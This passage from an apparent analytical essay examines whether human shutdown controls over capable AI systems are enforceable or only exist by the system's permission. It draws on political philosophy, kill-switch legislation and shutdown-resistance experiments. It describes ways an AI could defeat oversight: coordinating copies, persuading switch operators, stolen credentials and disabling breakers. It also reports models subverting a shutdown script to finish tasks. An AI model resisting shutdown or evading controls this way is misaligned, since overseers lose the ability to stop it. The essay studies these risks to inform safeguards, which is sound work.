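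Under the counterfactual test, the officials still have only a permitted control, since the system is able to void the panel and only its aims keep it from doing so. But they are better off than the slave of a kind master, who decides each day how to treat him. This system leaves every shutdown decision to the officials, even when it thinks their choice is foolish, so "grant" is a poor word for the control they have. They still can't ensure that the system remains controllable, and if its deference failed, the panel would not protect them.

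Finally, the system may be unable to change the disposition. In one version of this case, the system could come to oppose shutdown, but a barrier would stop it from acting. The officials would then have an enforceable control, although Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since it might find a way round the barrier. In the other version, the system can't come to oppose shutdown at all. The counterfactual test is awkward to apply here because it supposes a change of aim that can't happen. It is more useful to ask what keeps the aim fixed and whether the system can change whatever that is. If the disposition is on a chip that the system can't alter or bypass, the officials have an enforceable control because of the chip rather than the panel.

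### Whether hard-wired desires leave an agent

Sparrow doubted that a system with hard-wired limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck replies with the examples of God and ordinary people. Most of us couldn't form a real desire to torture an innocent child for fun, perhaps because of our biology or psychology, and nobody thinks this stops us from being agents.

Luck admits that this is a single desire and that Sparrow may have meant a much larger set. Fixed deference would exclude many plans, since almost any project might go better if the officials couldn't interrupt it. But an accountant who can't bring herself to steal is also kept from countless schemes by that one scruple. The number of plans a limit excludes is therefore a poor measure of how much agency it removes.

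This dispute matters less to the officials than to Sparrow, because they would have what they need either way, as long as the engineers had fixed the right disposition. If hard-wiring stopped the system from being an agent, the comparison with a lock would be almost literally true, and the system couldn't dominate the officials, because on Pettit's account only agents can dominate. If it remained an agent, it couldn't want to void their panel.

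Engineers may well fix the wrong priority. Sparrow warns that locking in a machine's motives makes its fixed idea of people's interests more likely to differ from their own. Deference reduces this risk because it fixes whose instructions count and leaves open what is good for people. Some risk remains, since even "shut down" is hard to define. Soares and colleagues imagine a system partway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal comes. Abandoning all its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

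"The officials" is hard to define too. A system that must always obey whoever turns two keys will obey a thief who has stolen them, and one that must obey three named people will obey nobody after they retire. People would want to correct such mistakes, and a corrigible system is supposed to let them, so a disposition that nobody can change defeats part of its purpose. A disposition that people can change but the system can't is better. But then the officials' panel works only while whoever can change the disposition, most likely the developer, permits it.

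### Control at design and control now

People who gave a superior system a fixed goal and no working switch would be like a gunner, who aims a cannonball but can't steer it after firing. They would determine what the system did, perhaps for centuries, but nobody alive later would control it. Built-in deference is different because the engineers have fixed how the system responds to later choices. If officials decide on Tuesday that it shouldn't run on Wednesday, it doesn't. The officials are exercising control now, through a disposition that other people built in years ago. Defenders of built-in deference are right on this point, provided that the system still has that disposition and the officials still know enough to make real choices.

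The comparison with a locksmith, who cuts each lever to a pattern, also assumes that the engineers know what they have made. Engineers who train a system reward it for behaving well in the situations they have thought of, and can only hope that it has learned to defer in others. Thorstad explains and criticises a theorem about this by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training leaves every set of aims that would have earned the highest reward equally likely. If the system gives enough weight to the future, then in a suitably constructed new situation each set of aims that favours shutdown has an equally likely counterpart that favours staying on. The chance that the system accepts shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls as the system gains more ways to continue.

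Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't have to learn separately not to steal an unattended albino snake, and present AI models also apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly. This is a good objection to treating all the possible aims as equally likely, but it doesn't show which aim the officials' own system has learned. If resistance never had a chance of success in training, a system that learned to stop whenever two keys are turned would have behaved identically to one that learned to stop whenever it couldn't get away with carrying on. The engineers could have thought they were building in deference in either case, but only the first system would give the officials any control.

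## The view that all control over stronger parties rests on their consent

A president cannot observe why her generals obey her. They may believe that soldiers should obey civilians, or they may obey only because no good moment for a coup has come, and in quiet years they would behave the same way in either case. She has no soldiers of her own to use against theirs. Yet almost everyone would say that she commands the army, so it seems unfair to tell the three officials that their control is only a grant from their system, just because the system could void the panel.

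The objection is that this charge is too broad. If it applies to anyone whose power a stronger party could end, it applies to every president, judge and king, and would not distinguish the officials' position from theirs.

### Force on the side of the governed

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. He argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. By this he meant people's belief that the government is useful, and their beliefs about who has a right to power and property. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

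A tyrant who rules by fear still depends on consent. One man can physically overpower only a few people, so those who fear him fear what others would do on his orders. Each guard obeys partly because he expects the other guards to obey, and the tyrant would be helpless if enough of them stopped at the same time. Writing about the earliest governments, Hume calls the people's acquiescence voluntary and "therefore precarious", a word that comes from the Roman precarium.

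Under the counterfactual test, an emperor has only permitted control over his guards, because his orders would fail if they turned against him with the same swords and posts. It is then unclear why a switch that a system honours should count for less than an order that an army obeys.

Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge, went further than Hume two centuries earlier. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (c. 1548, translated by Harry Kurz in 1942) argues that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and the power his subjects give him. They don't need to attack him, because he will fall like a great statue without its pedestal if they resolve to stop serving him.

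But La Boétie also thought it a great misfortune to have a master, because nobody can be sure that a master will be kind when he always has the power to be cruel. Sparrow makes the same complaint. It is compatible with La Boétie's belief that every tyrant rules by permission, because the subjects can withdraw their permission only together. A million people could ruin the tyrant by refusing to serve, but if one of them refuses alone, the others will punish him.

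La Boétie also describes how the permission is distributed. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred. This chain ties millions to the tyrant. A ruler's safety therefore depends on who turns against him. Peasants would have to turn in vast numbers, but a few guards might be enough. La Boétie remarks that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

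### Generals who could depose a president

Scholars of civil-military relations study the modern version of the emperor's problem, which Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, describes as how to have armed forces strong enough to protect a society and obedient enough not to threaten it. After thirty years of American experience, Feaver emphasises norms, chiefly the norm that civilians "have the right to be wrong", though he says this norm strains military professionalism. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes his view that civilians are rightfully in charge even when they are less expert.

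Civilian control of the military is a good example for the objector. Like a system with fixed deference, a professional army is stronger than the people who command it and often better informed, yet it stops when they tell it to, even if it thinks the order is foolish. People generally accept civilian control as real even though it relies on norms.

The word "rightfully" adds less to the argument than it seems to, because nobody disputes that the three officials have a right to stop their system. That right gives an obedient system a reason to stop, just as the president's right gives a loyal general a reason to obey. The question is what would happen if the stronger party no longer cared about that right.

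A republican might answer that the president isn't at her generals' mercy, since the public and the rest of the army would resist a coup, but then she depends on them instead.

### Simpson's argument that nobody can be free

Pettit holds that the law protects citizens from one another, and that citizens protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it with votes, protests and, in the last resort, revolution. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this can't work. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so citizens must be able to do it together. But a group that could bring down a government could also crush any one of its members. Only the group's own restraint prevents this, and Pettit holds that a master's restraint doesn't make his slave free. So the people dominate each individual if they can act together, and the state does if they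 can't.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can, just as any two of the officials can stop their system. If one master wants to attack and the other two are kind, either kind master could let the attack succeed by changing her mind, so they clearly dominate him. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before anyone attacked, but the slave would still be wise to stay in their favor, and Simpson concludes that he is still unfree.

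One could reply that a person dominates another only if she could interfere without anyone else changing their mind. None of the three kind masters could do this. But no ordinary citizen could check the state in this way either, so by this standard the people would have no power over their government. Simpson compares this to a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff to turn their keys at the same instant. None can launch the missiles alone, but together they clearly have the power to do so.

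Simpson's most telling case is a Dalit, a member of the castes that others called untouchable, who draws water from an Indian village's shared well. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that everyone in the village now rejects caste, and he draws water without thinking of danger. Only his neighbours' convictions protect him, so on Pettit's principle he is no freer than the slave of a kind master. Simpson concludes that the principle must be wrong. He argues that other people could join forces against anyone who lives among them, "kings, presidents and generals too", so freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

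If Simpson is right, the objector's case is much stronger, because the stronger side's restraint can be enough to leave the weaker side free. The officials might then be free under a system with sufficiently firm principles. But Simpson accepts reliance on virtue because people could escape their neighbours' joint power only by living in isolation. People can live in society without building a superior system, so they do not have to accept the same danger from one.

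### The reply from Lovett and Pettit

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, break Simpson's argument into ten steps. They agree that only the people can control the state and that self-restraint doesn't remove domination. For the sake of argument, they also accept that the people control the state as a potential team, meaning individuals who could act together but have not yet done so. They reject the fifth step, which assumes that if the people have real abilities as a potential team, every other potential team has them too.

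A group can interfere with someone, they argue, only if it meets three conditions:

1. Each member wants the group to interfere.
2. All of them know that they all want this, and know that the others know it.
3. They all know of a plan for doing it, or at least of a way to make one.

Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could together overpower her. Two of them might want to attack her, but neither knows that the other does too. Asking a neighbour to join in is dangerous, because in a generally healthy society that person will probably be appalled. Lovett and Pettit say that these neighbours do not dominate her, although they might come to do so.

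A group is a "capable team" if it has the knowledge and the plan it needs to act and lacks only the wish. Lovett and Pettit give the example of an African-American who enters a café full of white customers in a southern state in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if any customer orders him to leave, the others will help force him out. The customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

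This distinction also answers the charge about the people as a whole. In a healthy democracy, citizens are a capable team against the state but only a potential team against each citizen. They know that many others would support a protest against an unconstitutional government, civic groups are ready to organise one, and past protests provide a plan. Nothing similar prepares them to attack a random individual, and the norms that help them resist a government would turn them against anyone who suggested such an attack.

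The reply works well for large numbers of strangers but less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters might very easily discover one another's wishes and agree on a plan, which would give the slave good reason to fear them. They maintain that the masters don't dominate him until this happens, and that he fears the probability that it will. But if a single conversation would be enough, the distinction is little comfort to him, and his safety depends on the kind of probability that Carter and Kramer care about. Simpson continued the exchange in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

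### How an army differs from a machine

These conditions explain why a president's control over her army can rest on more than its permission. The army has a chain of command and plans for fighting foreign enemies, but to turn it against her, a general must find out which of his colleagues would join him, and any of them might report him. The jogger's hostile neighbours face much the same problem. Some armies do depose governments. If officers discuss a coup openly and remember how the last one went, they are a capable team, and the president holds office only because they permit it.

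A single AI system does not need to find out whether others would join it in resisting. Many copies of one system may not need to consult one another either. Because they share the same training, a copy that is inclined to resist has good evidence that the others are too, and a plan that seems obvious to one will probably seem obvious to all. The copies could then meet the second and third conditions without exchanging a message. Copies with different instructions or information may still reach different conclusions, but it would be a mistake to assume that a thousand copies would decide as independently as a thousand soldiers.

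Generals also have much the same abilities as the civilians they obey. They sleep and make mistakes, and a president's advisers can understand what they are planning. Hume and La Boétie relied on this kind of equality. La Boétie says that nature cast everyone in the same mould. Hume observes in *Of the Original Contract* that people are so nearly equal in bodily force, and even in mental powers, that only their own consent could at first have brought them under any authority.

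The claim that force is on the side of the governed is about human beings, and it would be false of a system that could outwit any group of people and had machines to act for it. While the system still needed people to supply its electricity and repair its servers, they would keep some of the power that La Boétie urged subjects to use against a tyrant. If machines took over this work, people would still need the system's consent to switch it off, but it would no longer need theirs. By contrast, a president and her army need each other's consent, since soldiers depend on the society they could overpower for pay, food and recruits.

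A president can also dismiss a general and appoint another. Rost says that replacing personnel "has no analogue when the agent is not a person". This is slightly overstated, because an owner can replace one AI system with a rival developer's. But a general's dismissal takes effect because his staff, driver and sentries stop obeying him. The officials have no such people to rely on. They must stop their system before they can replace it, and they built the panel to do that.

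Finally, a general who attempts a coup and fails may face prison or execution, and so may every officer who joined him. People could punish a system for a failed attempt by shutting it down or retraining it, so a system that doubts its chances has something to lose. But a system that has disabled its off-switch no longer has to fear the officials, while a general still has to fear the other officers after a successful coup. Punishing individual copies may not deter them either, because a copy that cares only about a goal it shares with the others loses little if it is deleted and the others keep pursuing that goal.

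### What kept revocation real

Human institutions have sometimes taken power back from people who could have kept it. The social pressure that made the Roman dictators Rost describes step down worked only because other Romans could see whether they were keeping to their terms. A dictator's mandate was also limited to preserving the constitution, so he had no authority to alter it.

Such limits gradually fail when that pressure weakens. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who traces how emergency powers expanded beyond their original limits during the twentieth century and increasingly became a normal way of governing. Rost also cites Ferejohn and Pasquino, who see a flaw in the design because the mechanisms for handing over emergency power are stronger than those for getting it back.

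Legislators can take power back from a central bank partly because they don't have to accept the bank's account of its own performance. Anyone can compare inflation with the target, and legislators have staff economists who can question the bank's reasoning. If the only people who understood inflation worked for the bank, legislators would still have the legal power to replace its governors but wouldn't know when to use it.

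A weak formal power can be effective if someone else with power over the outcome is also unwilling to go along. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a European Commission proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes. This obliged the Commission only to review the proposal, but the Commission withdrew it. It said it did so because the proposal lacked support in the Council, where member states' governments vote, and not because it accepted the parliaments' objections.

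### Several systems that must agree

Rost assumes a single system for simplicity, and suggests that several systems with different goals might check one another. Suppose five developers each supply the officials with one system. Each system operates its own relay, and any one relay can cut the power to all five. When two officials turn their keys, the order goes to every system, so the shutdown fails only if all five refuse. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the shutdown fails once in 100,000 attempts.

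That figure depends heavily on the five systems being independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that they share a fault that makes them all refuse, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. The shutdown then fails about 2 per cent of the time, and adding five hundred systems with the same fault would not lower that rate. One system might also persuade the others to refuse. Each relay must also be out of the other systems' reach, or the most capable system could disable all of them.

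Simpson's dilemma also applies here, because systems that together can restrain any one of them may also be able to overpower the officials. Five systems are more like his three masters than like a whole people. Lovett and Pettit's reply suggests that designers should make it easy for a system to report another's defiance and hard for systems to agree to defy an order. Suppose a system seeking such an agreement has to approach the other four one at a time, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of reporting it. It would avoid being reported only about 6 per cent of the time. But systems that could infer one another's wishes, or signal in ways that people couldn't read, wouldn't have to take this risk.

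### How many must turn, and at what cost

With five systems, the officials can enforce their control against any four, but all five together could defeat it, so it still depends on their collective permission. Similarly, a president can enforce an order against one mutinous general, because the others will carry it out, but not against the whole army. The counterfactual test therefore has to specify how many independent parties turn against the control, since one is enough to defeat the officials' original panel.

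The risk each of them takes also matters. Suppose a general needs nine other commanders to join his coup, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining and will otherwise report him. He succeeds about 13 per cent of the time, so the coup is a good bet only if he would gain at least 6.5 times as much from success as he would lose from failure. Now suppose ten copies of a system need to act together, and each of the other nine has a 99 per cent chance of joining the first. They succeed about 91 per cent of the time, so the attempt is a good bet unless they would lose more than ten times as much from failure as they would gain from success. For a single system that is certain to succeed, the penalty for failure makes no difference.

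The objector is right that a president needs her army's permission to command it, and that her control is still real. But some permission is harder to withdraw than others. Many people would have to turn against the president to end her command, most of them at great personal risk. Officials who need an AI system's permission to shut it down can lose that control when a single system changes its aim, and the more capable the system is, the less it risks by withdrawing permission.

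## The view that some controls can be kept out of the system's reach

An AI system needs chips and electricity to run and, for most work, a network connection. People who control these can take them away without the system's permission. A general who turns against his president, by contrast, can still walk, speak and shoot. Clegg relied on the system's physical dependence when he answered Bostrom by pointing to the power station. Vermeer similarly told Hall that the physical environment is the most obvious control because people have to be physically present to do many things.

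People who hold this view can agree with Sparrow that kindness is no safeguard, but they deny that a more intelligent system must be able to defeat every control. A prisoner may be much cleverer than his guard and still be unable to open his cell from inside. The counterfactual test changes a system's aim but leaves its abilities and access as they are. If nothing connects the system to a breaker, and nobody in the room with the breaker is working for it, the breaker will cut the power whatever the system's aim is.

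### Five places to stop a system

Suppose the three officials' system runs in a data centre. The quickest way to stop it is for an operator to type a command that ends the program, which doesn't affect anything else in the building. But other software has to carry out that command. The command stops an unwilling system only if the system can't alter that software, can't restart itself and hasn't left a second copy running. A system that administers its own servers could probably do all three.

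The officials could also cancel the system's credentials, such as the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach files, other machines and paid services. The program would keep running but have little to act on. This works only if the system has no other credentials and no power over the service that issues them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, OpenAI said the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Cancelling the credentials OpenAI had issued would not have cancelled the stolen ones.

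At the data centre, staff can switch off the servers by hand or pull out the network cable. But they have to know which machines the system is using and be able to reach them. If the system controls the door locks, staff may be locked out, and if it keeps the list of which program runs where, they may go to the wrong machines. Pulling the cable disconnects the machines but leaves the system running on them.

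Cutting all power to a data centre stops every machine in it, including any that nobody listed. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so people must be able to shut these off too, with switches that the system can't operate. They must also be willing to cut the power, which is a much easier decision if the breaker feeds only servers than if it also feeds a hospital.

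The last place is the chip, which could stop unless it keeps receiving the keep-alive signal that Nitzberg described. Each signal would need an expiry time and a signature that the chip can check, or the system could record one signal and replay it forever. The system must not be able to read the signing key, nobody must be able to alter the chip to skip the check, and every chip that could run the system must have the check built in. Once the signals stopped, the system could still run until the last one expired, which might take a minute or a week. Nitzberg told Hall that a kill switch for AI is still more of an aspiration than a reality.

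Having all five controls helps only if they fail for different reasons. If one administrator's login works for the servers, the accounts, the doors and the generators, a system that steals that login defeats most of the controls at once.

### When a system runs in more than one place

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. He thinks an emergency shutdown is possible, in theory and in practice, at the simplest level, where the system is centralised and its operator controls all of it. He thinks stopping everything would be much harder at the other two levels, which are decentralised because people have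 given AI programs permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems.

Papernot describes a hard case in which someone uses AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another. Defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, because a single survivor could start spreading again. If they had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each copy, they would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all of ten copies, but only a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of a thousand.

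One reply is that the largest AI models, unlike worms, need many specialised chips. Copies could therefore run in far fewer places, and a check built into all of those chips could stop every copy. This is a good reply as long as only large models are dangerous and all the chip makers cooperate, but it doesn't cover small programs that the system has written and left running on ordinary computers. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. The physical argument is much weaker for a system that people have given permission to spread.

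### What lawmakers have asked for

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Anadolu Agency reports that it covers companies that offer such a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to block new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, because the Act gives the government no direct access to its servers.

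Whether this amounts to an enforceable control depends on what it means to be able to shut a system down. A company whose model has always stopped on command has that ability in one sense, even if the model could refuse. According to the sponsors' summary, in a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill requires a "technical capability". The summary does not mention trying it on a model that resists. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, says in the same release that humans should be able to say stop "no matter how capable these systems become", which only an enforceable control could guarantee. Homeland Security could still require such a control in its rules, which would be due 90 days after the bill became law.

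The government could issue an emergency order to shut down a system if, among other triggers, the system had sabotaged an earlier instruction to shut down. The company could obey if it had kept another shutdown method that the system couldn't sabotage, but the order wouldn't supply one.

The Act also favours mild measures. Lieu writes that the government should "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". This is sensible for a malfunction because it spares users a shutdown. But the first restriction would alert a system trying to avoid shutdown that one might follow, and the system could use the time to copy itself elsewhere. The bill does call for orders that fit the urgency of the incident, so officials who recognised resistance early could go straight to a shutdown.

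In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies would meet the government's standard and stop there. His worry is most serious if the standard only requires a switch to exist. If it required a switch that worked against a resisting model, even minimal compliance would be an important achievement. Broadband Breakfast reported that in late November the bill was still in committee and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended.

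Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch was feasible, but did not itself require one, as The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports. It went further than the Act by asking for recommendations under which an independent body would keep verifying that the switch works, an aim listed in Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Jason Goldman, one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, described the issue as "whether a model can be reliably shut down" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). A verifier could not settle that question by only watching cooperative models shut down. Of the measures in these proposals,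 the check on resistance that Al Bayan reported comes closest to requiring an enforceable control.

The agencies' report proposes letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal has no legal force until legislators pass it. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that by late November Newsom had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days.

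Saxena writes that the power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain a dangerous system. A legal order is a good remedy when the developer refuses. If the developer is unable to contain the system, the state needs someone else who can, such as the data centre's owner or the electricity company, with a switch that doesn't rely on the developer's software.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. It calls for mechanisms that let people safely deactivate certain systems, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it doesn't address a system escaping human control. They consider the practical effect of such mechanisms debatable.

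The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The objection in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that the superintelligences would come from the United States. This is a fair point about the location of any national control, and it would apply even to a British switch that no British system could resist. But it gives no reason to think such a switch wouldn't work on systems in Britain.

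NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes new guardrails because he thinks the United States could lose its lead over China as a result, and because he thinks the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. Lieu's office unintentionally gives the second reason some support when it says that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models, an approach the office calls awkward. But legal power over a company can stop a model only if the company itself can stop it, and Trump's position would not require companies to have a shutdown switch or to ensure that it works on a system that resists.

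### Persuading the people at the switch

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks kill switches won't work in the long run. He told CNN, in remarks quoted by Business Today, that a superintelligent system will be able to persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it. A system that could persuade anyone would defeat all five controls, even if the hardware had no faults, because someone has to decide to type the command, open the breaker or withhold the signal. It could also persuade people to act for it, for example by convincing a technician that plugging the cable back in will save patients.

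The officials could try to protect themselves by never reading anything the system writes. They would then have to judge it from electricity meters, independent logs and inspectors who don't use it either. This is worth doing, but it leaves the officials less informed, and it achieves nothing if the logs and the inspectors' reports pass through the system before reaching them.

They could also make the system shut down when nobody acts. Suppose it shuts down every Friday unless all three officials sign a renewal, and it can talk each official into signing nine times in ten even when they have good reason to stop it. If its successes are independent, it survives one Friday 73 per cent of the time but ten Fridays in a row only 4 per cent of the time. With the original panel, the same system would defeat any one attempt to stop it 97 per cent of the time. However, one official could now stop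 the system alone, which the two-key rule was meant to prevent.

These figures are too favourable to the officials, because someone who has accepted an argument once will probably accept it again the next week. If the system succeeds with each official 99 times in 100, it lasts ten weeks 74 per cent of the time. Experiments can measure how persuasive current systems are, but Hinton is talking about systems much more persuasive than people. Against such systems, the replies only delay defeat unless people limit what the system can say and to whom.

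### When a shutdown costs too much

A system can also become hard to shut down without persuading anyone to keep it running. Papernot told NDTV that as institutions come to rely on AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop their legitimate work, at an "enormous" cost. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks this growing dependence is a more concrete risk than machines developing a will of their own. Minsky described the same kind of dependence earlier, in his example of the computer that runs a country's economy.

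Suppose that a dangerous system would do 100 units of harm if the officials left it running, and that shutting it down would do 1 unit of harm through lost services. The officials should turn their keys as soon as they think there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If hospitals, payroll and traffic lights come to depend on the system and the harm from shutting it down rises to 50 units, they should wait until the chance is above 50 per cent. The panel still works and the officials are still acting reasonably, but a system that can predict them can now misbehave far more before they act.

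People can reduce the harm caused by a shutdown, unlike a superior system's persuasiveness. Hospitals can keep paper procedures and staff who remember how to use them. The Kill Switch Act could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or to an earlier version of the system. Drills show whether hospitals can manage for a day without the system. But backups cost money every year, and people are likely to cut them during the long periods when nothing goes wrong.

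### Guarding the switch with another AI

If people are too slow or too easy to persuade, they might have a second AI watch the first and stop it. Vermeer has explored an extreme version in which "hunter/killer" agents would track down and disrupt a rogue system. Hall calls this far more speculative than cutting the power.

The officials could install a guardian that alone controls the relay. If the guardian is much weaker than the system, the system may deceive or disable it, as it could have done with the officials. A guardian strong enough to withstand the system could probably defeat the officials too. When two officials turn their keys, the system stops only if the guardian agrees, so they now need the guardian's permission instead of the system's. A second guardian to watch the first would raise the same problem, and having several systems check one another helps only to the extent that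 they would not jointly refuse a shutdown.

If the officials wire the guardian so that it can stop the system but can't prevent them from doing so, they lose nothing by adding it. Their own keys work as before, and the guardian may catch something they would have missed. They depend on its permission only for shutdowns they couldn't carry out themselves. With the hunter/killer agents, every shutdown would be of that kind, because people would release the agents only after losing the ability to reach the rogue system. They would then also need a way to stop the agents, which would be capable and spread across the world's computers.

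A guardian can also be a narrow system that cannot plan. A detector, for example, could measure how much data leaves the building and cut the cable when the amount exceeds a fixed limit. It may do this better than any person, and it poses little threat to the officials, but an AI system that has learned the limit can stay just below it.

### Limits before superiority

Each physical control depends on conditions that people have to maintain. The system must not run the generators, have the signing secret or spare credentials, or get help from anyone in the machine room. A superior system could change these conditions and interfere with attempts to restore them. If the officials decided to install a hand-operated breaker after their system had become superior, it would see the electrician's appointment in the calendar and could interfere. They need to install the breaker, and keep the system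 away from it, while the system is still unable to stop them.

By definition, a control is not enforceable against a system that could defeat it. The case for physical control is therefore a case for limiting what systems can do or reach before they become superior. Limiting what they can do is harder to arrange after the fact, because developers can train a more capable version faster than anyone can rebuild a data centre. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. A switch that passed its test on one model might be useless against a successor that appeared a month later. CalMatters adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would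 give the state some warning.

The Kill Switch Act covers systems that developers already sell on a very large scale, by which point customers may depend on them. Its emergency powers generally don't extend to incidents during structured testing. A model could therefore become superior inside a laboratory before most of the Act applied to it.

Limiting a system's reach sacrifices less of its usefulness, since a system can sort hospital records without access to the relay, but it still sacrifices some. The officials' system is useful partly because it runs the building's network and drafts their briefings, and those two jobs also let it reach the panel and influence their judgement. To keep an enforceable switch, the officials would have to hire a network administrator and write their own briefings. A rival department that accepts the risk will get more work out of the same system, much as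 Trump fears that China would.

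## Whether present systems leave their shutdown controls alone

If the three officials let their system run the building's network because it does more work that way, they are relying on it to leave their panel alone. The panel's value then depends on how consistently the system is willing to do so. Since 2025, researchers have measured this willingness in existing AI models, mostly large language models working as agents, which can run commands, edit files and use other software. In a typical experiment, researchers give an agent a task, tell it partway through to stop, and record what it does next.

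### A maths test with a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, ran the best-known of these experiments. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. As Thorstad describes it, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would start a program to shut it down. If it complied, the remaining problems would go unsolved. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway, so a model that tried to get round the program and failed would count as compliant.

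The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

He finds it more surprising that telling the models to allow the shutdown did not always work. With that instruction in the user's message, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that the model should accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave this instruction priority over any other.

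The position of the instruction mattered too. A system prompt is text that a model's deployer places before the conversation, and developers generally train models to give it more weight than a user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording, including the demand for priority, raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. Thorstad's figure of 2 per cent is for nearly the same wording in the user's message, so placement is the most likely explanation for the gap.

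If so, these two figures come close to a real counterfactual test, because Grok 4 had the same abilities and the same access to the shutdown program with either placement, and only its inclination to allow the shutdown differed. The program stopped it about 98% of the time with one placement and about 3% with the other. By the definition, the program was therefore a permitted control even with the placement where it nearly always worked.

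The developers and researchers could still stop the model, however. The program was a second, easily disabled switch that the researchers had put within the model's reach to see whether the model would interfere with it, and nothing in the experiment kept them from ending a trial from outside.

### Whether unclear instructions explain the resistance

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks conflicting instructions explain the models' resistance more simply than a drive to survive does. The models had orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and nobody had clearly told them which came first. According to Thorstad, the team told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that they could shut themselves down by running the command again. Resistance disappeared completely, and it did not return when the team told the models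 that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

The DeepMind researchers also removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and again the models always complied. This result is better evidence about motive than the original trials, because a model strongly motivated to keep running would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the math problems, while one motivated only to finish them would not.

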